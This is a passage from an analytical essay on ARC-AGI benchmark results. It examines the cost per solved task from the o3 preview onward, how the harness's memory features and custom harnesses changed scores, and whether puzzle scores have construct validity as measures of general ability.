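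$$\frac{456{,}000-2{,}680}{87.5-75.7}=\frac{453{,}320}{11.8}\approx 38{,}400\ \text{dollars per additional task}$$

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. The online workers recruited by LeGris and colleagues cost a little over $3 per solved evaluation task. At its lower setting, the o3 preview therefore cost about seven times as much as ARC Prize's human testers. At its higher setting, it cost about a thousand times as much overall, and nearly 8,000 times as much for each task that only the extra computing solved.

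The extra money at the higher setting paid for more samples (1,024 in all), not longer ones. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings. Each sample cost about $4.50, nearly as much as paying a person to do the task.

Much of that spending was wasted, because the higher setting also spent $4,560 on each task that six samples would have solved. If 1,024 samples had been bought only for the tasks the lower setting would miss (24.3 tasks' worth of points), each additional solved task would have cost about $9,400. That is still very expensive for one coloured-grid puzzle, but it is about a quarter of $38,400, and later systems might be able to determine when to stop sampling.

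Using about 170 times as much computation cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If that pattern continued, halving it again would take another 170-fold increase and cost about $78 million.

### Whether this was brute force

The preview's 1,024 samples look like the imaginary program's 500 tries. ARC Prize rejected the comparison, writing that the results weren't just brute-force computing and that giving GPT-4 more computing couldn't have produced them. Scaling up the older GPT models had produced scores of no more than 5%, far below what programs that blindly tried combinations of operations had reached years before.

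The evidence for the claim about GPT-4 is weaker than it seems. GPT-4o scored 5% with a single attempt per task, which is little evidence of what it would have scored with 1,024. The better argument is that, by a rough calculation, six samples were enough for 75.7%.

If a puzzle's rule combines six steps, each drawn from a list of 100 simple operations, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible rules. A blind search would try about half of them on average. A model that finds the rule within 1,024 samples must have narrowed the trillion candidates to about a thousand some other way. In bits, the unit Chollet uses, picking one rule from a trillion takes about 40 bits of information and picking one from 1,024 takes 10, so the model's knowledge and reasoning supplied the other 30 or so.

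This slightly overstates the role of guidance, because the model can consider and reject many rules within one long sample. If it examined 100 in each, it searched through about 100,000 altogether, which accounts for 17 bits and leaves 23 for guidance. By either estimate, guidance contributed more than search, and its share is larger with six samples. The calculation doesn't show where the guidance came from. OpenAI had trained the preview on public ARC tasks, so some of it may have come from practice on this type of puzzle rather than a general ability to find rules.

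A large bill also doesn't prove that a system needed all the computing it used. On one ARC task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the more expensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, according to ARC Prize (2025), and both solved it. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, the high setting regularly used more tokens than the medium one to reach the same answers, and wrong answers tended to take more tokens than right ones. A high cost per solved task can therefore come from reasoning that the solved tasks required, from needless checking of easy ones, or from long, failed attempts at other tasks. Only the first has much to do with how hard it was for the system to learn the rules.

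### One run, three prices

The $4,560 per task is ARC Prize's third cost estimate for the same run. OpenAI never sold the o3 preview or disclosed what it spent on the test, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the per-token price of another OpenAI model.

ARC Prize initially gave no cost for the higher setting. It put the cost of the lower setting's run on the 400 public tasks at $6,677, or about $17 per task. Given the number of tokens used, that works out to about $60 per million tokens. At that price, the higher setting's semi-private run would cost about $3,400 per puzzle, the early estimate that appears in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*.

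In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then the most expensive model on the market. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, thought o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much computing the preview had used. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives the resulting figure as around $200 per task for the lower setting. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

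| ARC Prize's estimate | Price per million tokens | Lower setting, per task | Higher setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 (implied) | About $20 | About $3,400 |
| March 2025 | About $600 (implied) | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Only the price changed between these rows. The same system had used the same 5.7 billion tokens to solve the same puzzles. At the March price, the lower setting's run would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit under which it had taken first place on the public leaderboard three months earlier. That increase is no reason to rate the preview's intelligence lower in March than in December.

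Even the final figure is a retail price. It includes whatever profit OpenAI makes on o3-pro, and a company can sell a model below cost to win customers. Token counts are a safer way than dollars to compare how much computing two systems needed, if the systems are similar in size. A direct count of calculations would be better than either.

### The falling cost of the same score

Later systems cost less per task than the preview did at $80 per million tokens. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize described this as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year, as quoted by Willison, who keeps a weblog on language models. A few months later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

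| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, higher setting | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5,200 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $12.90 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | $0.53 |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| Apr 2025 | o3, released version, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 | $87 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
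| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.90 |
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software (public tasks) | 75% | Under $8 | Under $11 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the preview's best score at less than 1/8,000 of the price per task, and at about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. Prices also fell steeply at the low end. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's small o4-mini scored 21% at about five cents per task, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per task for comparable results.

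These multiples need some discounting. The figure of 390 compares a real price with an estimate, and would have been about 290 with the first price list and about 2,900 with the second. The starting point was also unusually wasteful. Measured from the lower setting, which scored 75.7% at $27 per task, the price fell by a factor of about 50, although the score also rose. The later models had probably also been trained on many more ARC-style puzzles. A model trained on a type of rule needs less search to find it, so the developer had already paid for some of the saving on each puzzle during training.

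On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 cost only $2.52 per task but solved so few that each solution cost about $87. By December 2025, two general-purpose models were solving about a third of the tasks for a few dollars per solution. Poetiq, a start-up, then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that has the model propose an answer, criticise it and try again. The gain again came from paying for more search, but each additional solved task cost about $130, compared with $38,400 for the o3 preview.

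Later that month, Poetiq put a newer model into its system and got a higher score for less money. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports 75% on the public tasks for under $8 each. Poetiq said the model's highest effort setting was probably cheaper per task than the next-highest, because it reached correct answers sooner.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model had scored 90.4% on the semi-private tasks by July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, from the same month, reports that OpenAI's model scored over 90% on both grid versions at a "negligible" cost per task. Specialised programs also passed 90% that year within the competition's small computing budget.

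In the San Diego study of ARC-AGI-2, participants' pay came to roughly $12 to $14 per test grid solved. Both general-purpose models in the December rows cost less than that but failed more than half the tasks. A system that solves the easy tasks and fails the rest quickly looks better than it is on cost per solved task, so the measure means little without the score.

### Whether completed work is still getting cheaper

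ARC puzzles are a small and unusual sample of what people pay AI models to do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure the trend in cost on other benchmarks. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year among models that offered the best score for their price.

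The software estimate is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7, so a single rate leaves out a lot of variation.

Studies that track the price per token tend to find faster declines. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reports that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. But newer models often write many more tokens before they answer, so the price per token can fall sharply without a similar fall in the cost per solved problem. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* tracks the cost of reaching a given score and implies that it falls by a factor of about 64 a year on programming tests, though it covers a narrower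 range of work than Gundlach and colleagues do.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, is much more cautious. The study combines thousands of list prices with estimates of each model's capability to track how the price of constant capability changed across the market. The price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall during the last seven months of that period. The trend in the price per completed task was unclear. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year in logarithms, with a margin of error from a fall of nearly half to a more than fourfold rise. Another fell by 0.48, with a similarly wide margin.

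The first version of Zhu's study, from August 2026, reported a result for completed tasks, which the November version withdrew. The result relied on counts of the tokens each model used per task, which a tracking company, Artificial Analysis, had made only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months, so the index can't reflect any change in how many tokens a given model uses.

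The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers both expensive and cheap models. Also, failing to detect a fall in prices is not evidence that they stopped falling. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the index can't test the estimate because it includes only 14 of the 87 models the estimate depends on. The cost of reaching an old score almost certainly fell fast until late 2025. Whether it kept falling at that rate in 2026 is unclear, and the flat price per token since January is a reason for some doubt.

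The cost of setting a new record, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the best available model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The researchers ask evaluators to publish costs with scores because readers otherwise can't tell whether a higher score came from better methods or more spending.

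### What Astra paid for a game

ARC-AGI-3 belongs to this second, expensive category. Claude Opus 4.8 held the record in mid-2026 with a score of 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running the 55 semi-private games cost over $10,000, or more than $180 per game.

ARC Prize reports the total cost of running GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings under each of two harnesses. All twelve totals exceeded the $10,000 limit. Dividing four of the totals by 55, the number of games, gives a cost per game.

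| Harness and reasoning effort | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |
| Standard, max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| Provider Adapter, high | 99.9% | $18,817 | $342 |
| Provider Adapter, max | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |

These are costs per attempted game. Dividing them by the ARC-AGI-3 score wouldn't give the cost per solved game, because the score isn't the share of games solved. At a score of 99.9%, though, the two costs are nearly the same, since Astra must have completed practically every level.

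Astra's higher scores also cost less, mainly because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again. Under the Standard harness, Astra cost nearly twice as much with reasoning effort set to "none" as it did at the maximum, and scored little more than half as well. This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI got the high scores simply by spending more. With the o3 preview, a smaller budget would have lowered the score.

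### Which human figure to use

ARC Prize offers two figures for human cost. It paid participants $115 per session, in which they attempted about nine games, so each attempt cost about $12.78 before bonuses. It also estimates the energy a participant's brain used. A brain running on 20 watts for an hour and a half consumes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game.

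Astra's $342 is about 27 times the first figure and half a million times the second. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures quite what it appears to.

An employer choosing between Astra and a person would compare the cost of a finished job. Participants completed 42% of their plays of the public games, so each completed game cost about $30 in session fees plus a $5 bonus. That makes Astra roughly ten times as expensive as a person, or somewhat less on the hidden games, which people presumably complete less often. But ARC Prize's fee comes to $77 an hour because it had to persuade members of the public to visit a test centre. Someone paid $20 an hour would cost about $3.30 per attempt and $8 per completed game. For economic use, the fair comparison is with the going wage for a person who can reliably do the work, plus the employer's overheads, which can only be estimated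 loosely from an experiment with volunteers.

ARC Prize calls the brain's energy a closer comparison with AI than the participants' fee, arguing that the fee mostly pays for their time and willingness. That would be right if the AI figure were also for energy, but Astra's price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. Electricity's share of the price isn't public. Even if it were only a twentieth, the power for one game would cost about $17, some 26,000 times as much as the brain's. The brain also needs a body to play, and counting the whole body would raise the human energy figure about fivefold, but no plausible correction would close the gap. People are vastly more energy-efficient, which matters for judging how far current computers are from the physical limits of thinking but has little bearing on what a customer pays.

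For general ability in Chollet's sense, the right measure to compare with humans is the number of moves, or better still the amount of information, needed to learn the game, rather than dollars or watts. Astra already does better on moves than the median person who finishes.

These comparisons leave out costs from before the test for both the model and the human. Astra's price per game doesn't itemise what OpenAI spent on training, although the company presumably hopes to recover it from customers. The $12.78 excludes the participant's upbringing and schooling. Twenty years of brain energy would cost only about $700 at ARC Prize's electricity price, or about as much as two of Astra's games, but raising a child costs far more than that.

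Leaving out the cost of training makes sense when judging the economic use of an existing model, because the money is already spent and the developer can spread it over millions of users. One training run can also produce as many copies as there are computers to run them, whereas a person's upbringing produces one worker. But the omission is serious when judging learning efficiency, because a language model gets most of its knowledge from training.

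### Does high cost count against ability?

ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human efficiency, so a system that needs $4,560 worth of computing to recolour a grid does not meet it, however many grids it gets right.

Someone interested in what AI will be able to do may take the same cost to mean only that practical use will come later. ARC Prize predicted in December 2024 that the o3 preview's abilities would become competitive with human work fairly soon as prices fell. At a tenfold fall each year, the cost would have taken about three years to drop from $4,560 to $5, but it took little more than one. The initial cost was therefore a poor guide to the practical importance of the 87.5% score.

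But the systems that reached $5 were newer and better models, so their low cost is not evidence about the o3 preview. The preview's own price can change without any change in its ability, as it did when ARC Prize switched price lists in March 2025 and the bill rose tenfold. Cheaper chips or lower profits from competition would also change only the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut costs threefold each year, and they attribute the rest of the fall to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Only the part due to better methods means that AI needs less work to solve a problem. A high price is therefore evidence against ability only when it reflects a need for vast amounts of search.

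How cost grows with difficulty also matters. If a system costs ten times as much as a person on every task, falling prices will make it competitive within a few years. But if each step up in difficulty multiplies the cost, falling prices will make only a few more steps affordable. The o3 preview looked more like the second case, since it needed about 170 times as much computing to halve its failures. Even with prices falling tenfold a year, each further halving would take more than two years to become affordable. Its 87.5% therefore deserved less weight than its 75.7% as a sign of general ability.

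Astra's costs show no such pattern on ARC-AGI-3, where its best runs were among its cheapest. Its high cost is no reason to doubt that it can learn these games, but it does make Astra an uneconomical substitute for human players. Participants spent about ten minutes on each game, so at $342 a game, Astra costs about $2,000 for each hour of human play it replaces.

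## The model and the software around it

Astra's best runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than its worst ones, mainly because they used a different harness, the software around the model. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the harness supplies it again, so in a long game the harness largely determines what earlier information the model can use. This matters for the argument's fifth premise, that the ability belongs to the system the conclusion is about.

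### What happens between two moves

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what a harness controls. The harness can show the model the board as a picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a record of what just changed. It also controls the model's memory and tools, organises the model's planning, and sets how often it calls the model.

ARC Prize keeps nearly all of this to a minimum. Its guide to the harness, ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, and OpenAI's July 2026 description of the official test together give this picture of a turn:

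1. The harness sends the model the prompt, the history of the game so far and the current board as text.
2. The model reasons privately, often at length, then replies with exactly one action and any note it cares to add.
3. The harness passes the action to the game and adds the reply and the new board to the history.
4. It throws away the private reasoning.
5. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, it also drops the oldest messages.

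In cd82, the game with the bucket and the paint, a model's private reasoning might produce a plan to turn the bucket twice and then pour. If its reply names only the next key, the plan is lost by the following turn. The new input shows that the bucket has moved but not why, so the model has to work out the reason again. Writing "turn once more, then pour" in the reply preserves the plan. According to a repost of ARC Prize's June 2026 announcement, the foundation reworded its prompt to explicitly invite such notes.

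Notes also disappear when the harness drops the messages that contain them. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 boards. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, playing with different software, typically needed 213 moves to finish cd82, one of the shortest games it completed reliably. Under the official harness, a model at move 213 could no longer see about the first 170 moves or any notes from them that it had not copied forward. *PRO-LONG* also reports that the agents ARC Prize used at launch saw only the last three to five boards.

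Two features of OpenAI's programming interface change this. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history so the model can use it on the next turn. When the history grows too long, compaction replaces it with a summary, whereas the official harness would cut off the beginning.

### OpenAI's experiment

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, did badly on small puzzle games. Its staff reviewed the model's attempts and saw it deliberating for a long time before each action without making progress. They built their own version of the harness with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, then reran the model on the 25 public games. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

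With its reasoning retained, OpenAI reports, Sol thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an interest in showing that the official score was too low. But ARC Prize later tested the same two features on Astra, using its own hidden games, and found a larger gain in points.

### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran Astra at every reasoning effort under both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which adds OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction.

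| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

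The best Provider Adapter run cost 28% less than the best Standard run. Failed games could distort that comparison, since a model may spend a lot on a game it never solves, so ARC Prize also compared 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort under both harnesses. In those cases, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

With OpenAI's memory features on, effort hardly affected the score, and each step up in effort made the run slightly cheaper. Under the Standard harness, the score fell by half, or 18 points, from "none" to "low" effort before climbing again. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so some of this could be chance. But Fox and colleagues give a margin of 3.5 points either way for GPT-5.5's average over five runs, which suggests a margin of about eight points for a single run. If Astra varies by a similar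 amount, the 18-point drop is probably real.

ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop. One possibility is that, with effort set to "none", Astra reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At "low", some of that reasoning may have moved into private reasoning, which the harness discards. Comparing the length and content of Astra's notes at the two settings could test this.

The table also shows that memory mattered more than reasoning effort in this comparison. Astra with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without those features. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's own earlier thinking, or a summary of it, but gave it no code to run and no hints about the games. The extra points therefore didn't come from a program that played the game for the model.

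Memory alone was not enough either, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%. Astra scores much higher than Sol whether or not the models can keep their reasoning.

| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning retained, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | No published score |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

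Most of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%, about 92 points, came from the better model rather than the better memory. With the harness held fixed, changing the model adds 55 points, and improving the memory then adds 37. If the memory is improved first, Sol gains 25 points on the public games, and changing the model then adds about 62, though that second step also switches to a different set of games.

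### Later models under both conditions

ARC Prize's 2026 results, announced on 4 December, show similar gaps for other models. The foundation's score table, *Results*, lists one score per model but not the harness used. The Standard scores below come from Faisal's news report, so they are less certain.

| Model | Standard harness | Score in ARC Prize's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% (Provider Adapter) |
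| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (harness not named) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% (Provider Adapter) |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the right-hand column. The three models' scores in that column are nearly the same, while their Standard scores differ by as much as 31 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also scores about eight points higher than GPT-6 Astra under the Standard harness, whereas scores under the Provider Adapter harness had almost no room left to improve.

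ARC Prize's table combines scores obtained under different conditions. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, both measured in July with the official harness of that time, in the same column as scores that depend on retained reasoning. Part of the apparent jump between July and September therefore comes from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test.

### Custom harnesses and Claude Opus 5

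Other developers did more than switch on memory features. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness with which Claude Opus 5 scored nearly the maximum. The software writes every board and move to a log file. Opus 5 can search the log, write and run programs, check their results, and queue a series of moves. The software carries out those moves before calling the model again.

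The post compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%, but the two scores almost certainly come from different games. The official score is from the 55 semi-private games. Strands Agents ran 25 games, the number in the public set, and ARC Prize does not give outsiders the hidden games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had already solved six of the 25 public games without a custom harness. The chipmaker Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW's technology news report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The report doesn't identify the games, but they were presumably the public ones too.

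*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), from another Nvidia project, provides a cleaner comparison. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games where it had scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. The project's software instructs the model to write a program that predicts the next board, correct the program whenever a prediction fails, and use it to search for a winning sequence of moves once the predictions are reliable. The result is more than twice Sol's score with OpenAI's two settings, so tools for writing and running code can improve scores well beyond what memory achieves alone.

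Fox and colleagues tested which parts of such a system helped. Their harness, PRO-LONG, keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games with ordinary coding tools and no record, and 41.2% with PRO-LONG. The record was of little use without a way to analyse it. When the model could only read the record, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%.

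The benefit also depended on the game. In cd82, where the current board shows most of what matters, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the record. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, it averaged 34.2% without the record and 100% with it. In that game, it wrote its own simulation and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. This is a real achievement for a system that writes its own code, but it is different from finding the route by thinking about the board.

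Some near-perfect scores are also partly the result of rerunning games and keeping the best scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the better result. They disclose this rule, but people in ARC Prize's study get no second run at a game they fail. An agent that solves each game half the time would score 50% on average, but about 97% if only the best of five attempts at each game counted. In PRO-LONG, keeping the best of five raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.2% to 60.1%.

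The foundation's documents conflict on how much a public score is worth. ARC-AGI-3's designers call the public games easier and, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* notes, warn against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. But according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder and scores should be higher on the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on the hidden games fits the designers' account. Whichever is right, developers can study the public games while they improve their software, but not the hidden ones.

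### What the model should be allowed to keep

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 through a minimal interface shared by all models. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to win and leaves the model to decide what to write down. This is reasonable because deciding what will matter later is part of learning an unfamiliar task, and a system with general ability ought to cope with the odd condition of forgetting whatever it doesn't write down. A common interface also stops each company from using a set-up that favours its own model.

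OpenAI replies that customers rarely use its models without their earlier reasoning. It trains the models to work with that reasoning in view, and both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retain it. OpenAI therefore recommends testing the models with the same memory settings as its products.

The comparison with people favours OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize aims to use the same testing procedure for humans and AI. Its human players had nowhere to write notes, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who lost every thought after each key press would do much worse than the human baseline, even with a notebook. The Provider Adapter harness carries reasoning forward, so it is closer to the conditions of the human test, but its results are harder to study because ARC Prize can't read that reasoning.

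A shared interface may also favor some companies over others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, nominally identical treatment could have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The gap between the two conditions varies widely among models, from about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to about 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model works without the memory its developer designed for it.

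Critics of the Astra launch objected instead to the most widely shared comparison, which set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% without it. TNW, which admits it printed that comparison, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) avoided the mistake, leading with Astra's lower figure and giving both costs.

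This criticism is correct about the comparison, but it doesn't make the 99.9% score false. Customers who build on OpenAI's interface can use the same combination that ARC Prize tested, so TNW goes too far when it adds that an assembled system earned the score while OpenAI sells a model. TNW also says that any developer can call the features involved, and OpenAI uses them in its own products.

### A test for custom software

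These disagreements are easier to settle once we know, for any harness, whether its makers built it for this benchmark or for general use, and whether it contains knowledge of the games.

Chollet made a similar distinction during the July dispute. According to The Decoder, he objected to harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every user can turn on. Retained reasoning and compaction are fair by that standard.

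When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness from Duke University, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly measured what people had put into the harness. ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from its official results partly for this reason.

A prompt can also give a model useful knowledge without giving it a solution. *VISTA* uses the same prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game, and the prompt describes none of them. But it includes instructions to use as few actions as possible, build a revisable model of the game, and predict what each move will do. ARC Prize's prompt gives only the goal, which is to win. VISTA's prompt therefore provides information about what the test rewards and advice on how to learn, neither of which the human players received.

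| Harness | General use or this benchmark? | Knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Provider Adapter | General features of the developer's interface | None about the games |
| Fox and colleagues | Built for long tasks, also tested on the dungeon game NetHack | Format of the boards and actions |
| *VISTA* | One template for several game benchmarks | Advice on strategy; the aim of using few actions |
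| Strands Agents | General toolkit, with parts adapted from PRO-LONG for these games | Format of the boards and actions |
| Zeng and colleagues | Presented as a harness for ARC-AGI-3 | A method for modelling unknown games |
| ARC Prize's replay program | Built for the public games | Complete solutions |

Most of these cases fall between the extremes. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes software that was built for the benchmark but has nothing about any particular game in its prompts or code. Its developer checked for accidental leaks and fixed those found, including ones in earlier versions. Using this software, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.12% on the public games. This is fair evidence that GPT-5.5 can work out new games when told to write and test a model of each one, but weaker evidence about what it would do in a situation where nobody had chosen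 the method for it.

PRO-LONG has a better claim to general use because it also helped in NetHack, where a game can last thousands of moves and death is permanent. Over five consecutive games, keeping the full record raised GPT-5.6's best progress score from 13.5% to 24.5% on average. A memory system that has succeeded only on 25 public games may depend on some feature those games share, so the gain in such a different setting makes it more plausible that PRO-LONG would help elsewhere.

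Running these harnesses unchanged on the hidden games would remove much of the doubt. ARC Prize already does this for a few open-source entries that cost no more than $10,000 to run. Running Fox and colleagues' harness with Fable 5 on the 25 public games cost $1,500, or $60 per game, and its average score was 94.6%. At that price, the 55 semi-private games would cost about $3,300.

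## Whether success carries over to other tasks

Even a perfect score on hidden games measures only performance on games. The argument's last premise is that the ability carries over, so that a system that can learn a maze with patrols could also learn bookkeeping or laboratory work. Psychologists faced the same problem with intelligence tests long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so nobody can check an intelligence test the way they would check a scale against a known weight.

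Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to assess it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety, that people infer from behaviour. A theory of the construct predicts how it relates to other things, and a test becomes more credible as its scores match those predictions.

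Bean and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences. They warn that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark has low construct validity, and they offer a checklist for benchmark designers.

The two most important checks are whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability, which psychologists call convergent validity, and whether they are largely independent of things the test isn't supposed to measure, which is discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. ARC-AGI would have convergent validity if systems with high scores also learned other unfamiliar tasks quickly. GPT-5.2 lost points when researchers replaced the digits in the puzzles with symbols, which was a small failure of discriminant validity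 because notation should not matter to a test of abstract reasoning.

### Why puzzle scores predict other abilities in people

In people, puzzle scores have good convergent validity. A simple model of test scores shows why, and also where the reasoning could fail for machines:

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+s_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, and $g_i$ is their level on the general factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test reflects that factor, and $s_{ij}$ covers everything specific to this person on this test, including practice and luck. Suppose all scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the specific terms are unrelated to each other and to $g$. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If a puzzle test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7, their correlation is 0.56.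 The best guess for someone two standard deviations above average on the puzzles is therefore about 1.1 above average in arithmetic.

Psychologists disagree about what produces the general factor in people. But people have similar brains and roughly similar childhoods, and hardly anyone spends years on a single type of puzzle, so the part of a score that is specific to one test stays fairly small. That part would be huge for a person who had seen the answers, and their score would be useless for guessing how well they do arithmetic. Test publishers keep their questions secret for this reason.

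A developer can increase a machine's specific term as far as money and ingenuity allow without changing $g$. The loading also depends on the population tested, not only on the test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, stresses that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Whether ARC-AGI measures anything like that in machines therefore depends on which machines are included. It could do so among general-purpose commercial models but not among programs written for the ARC contest.

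### Solvers built for the test

The contest programs are the best evidence that a high score doesn't entail general ability. Four of them work in quite different ways.

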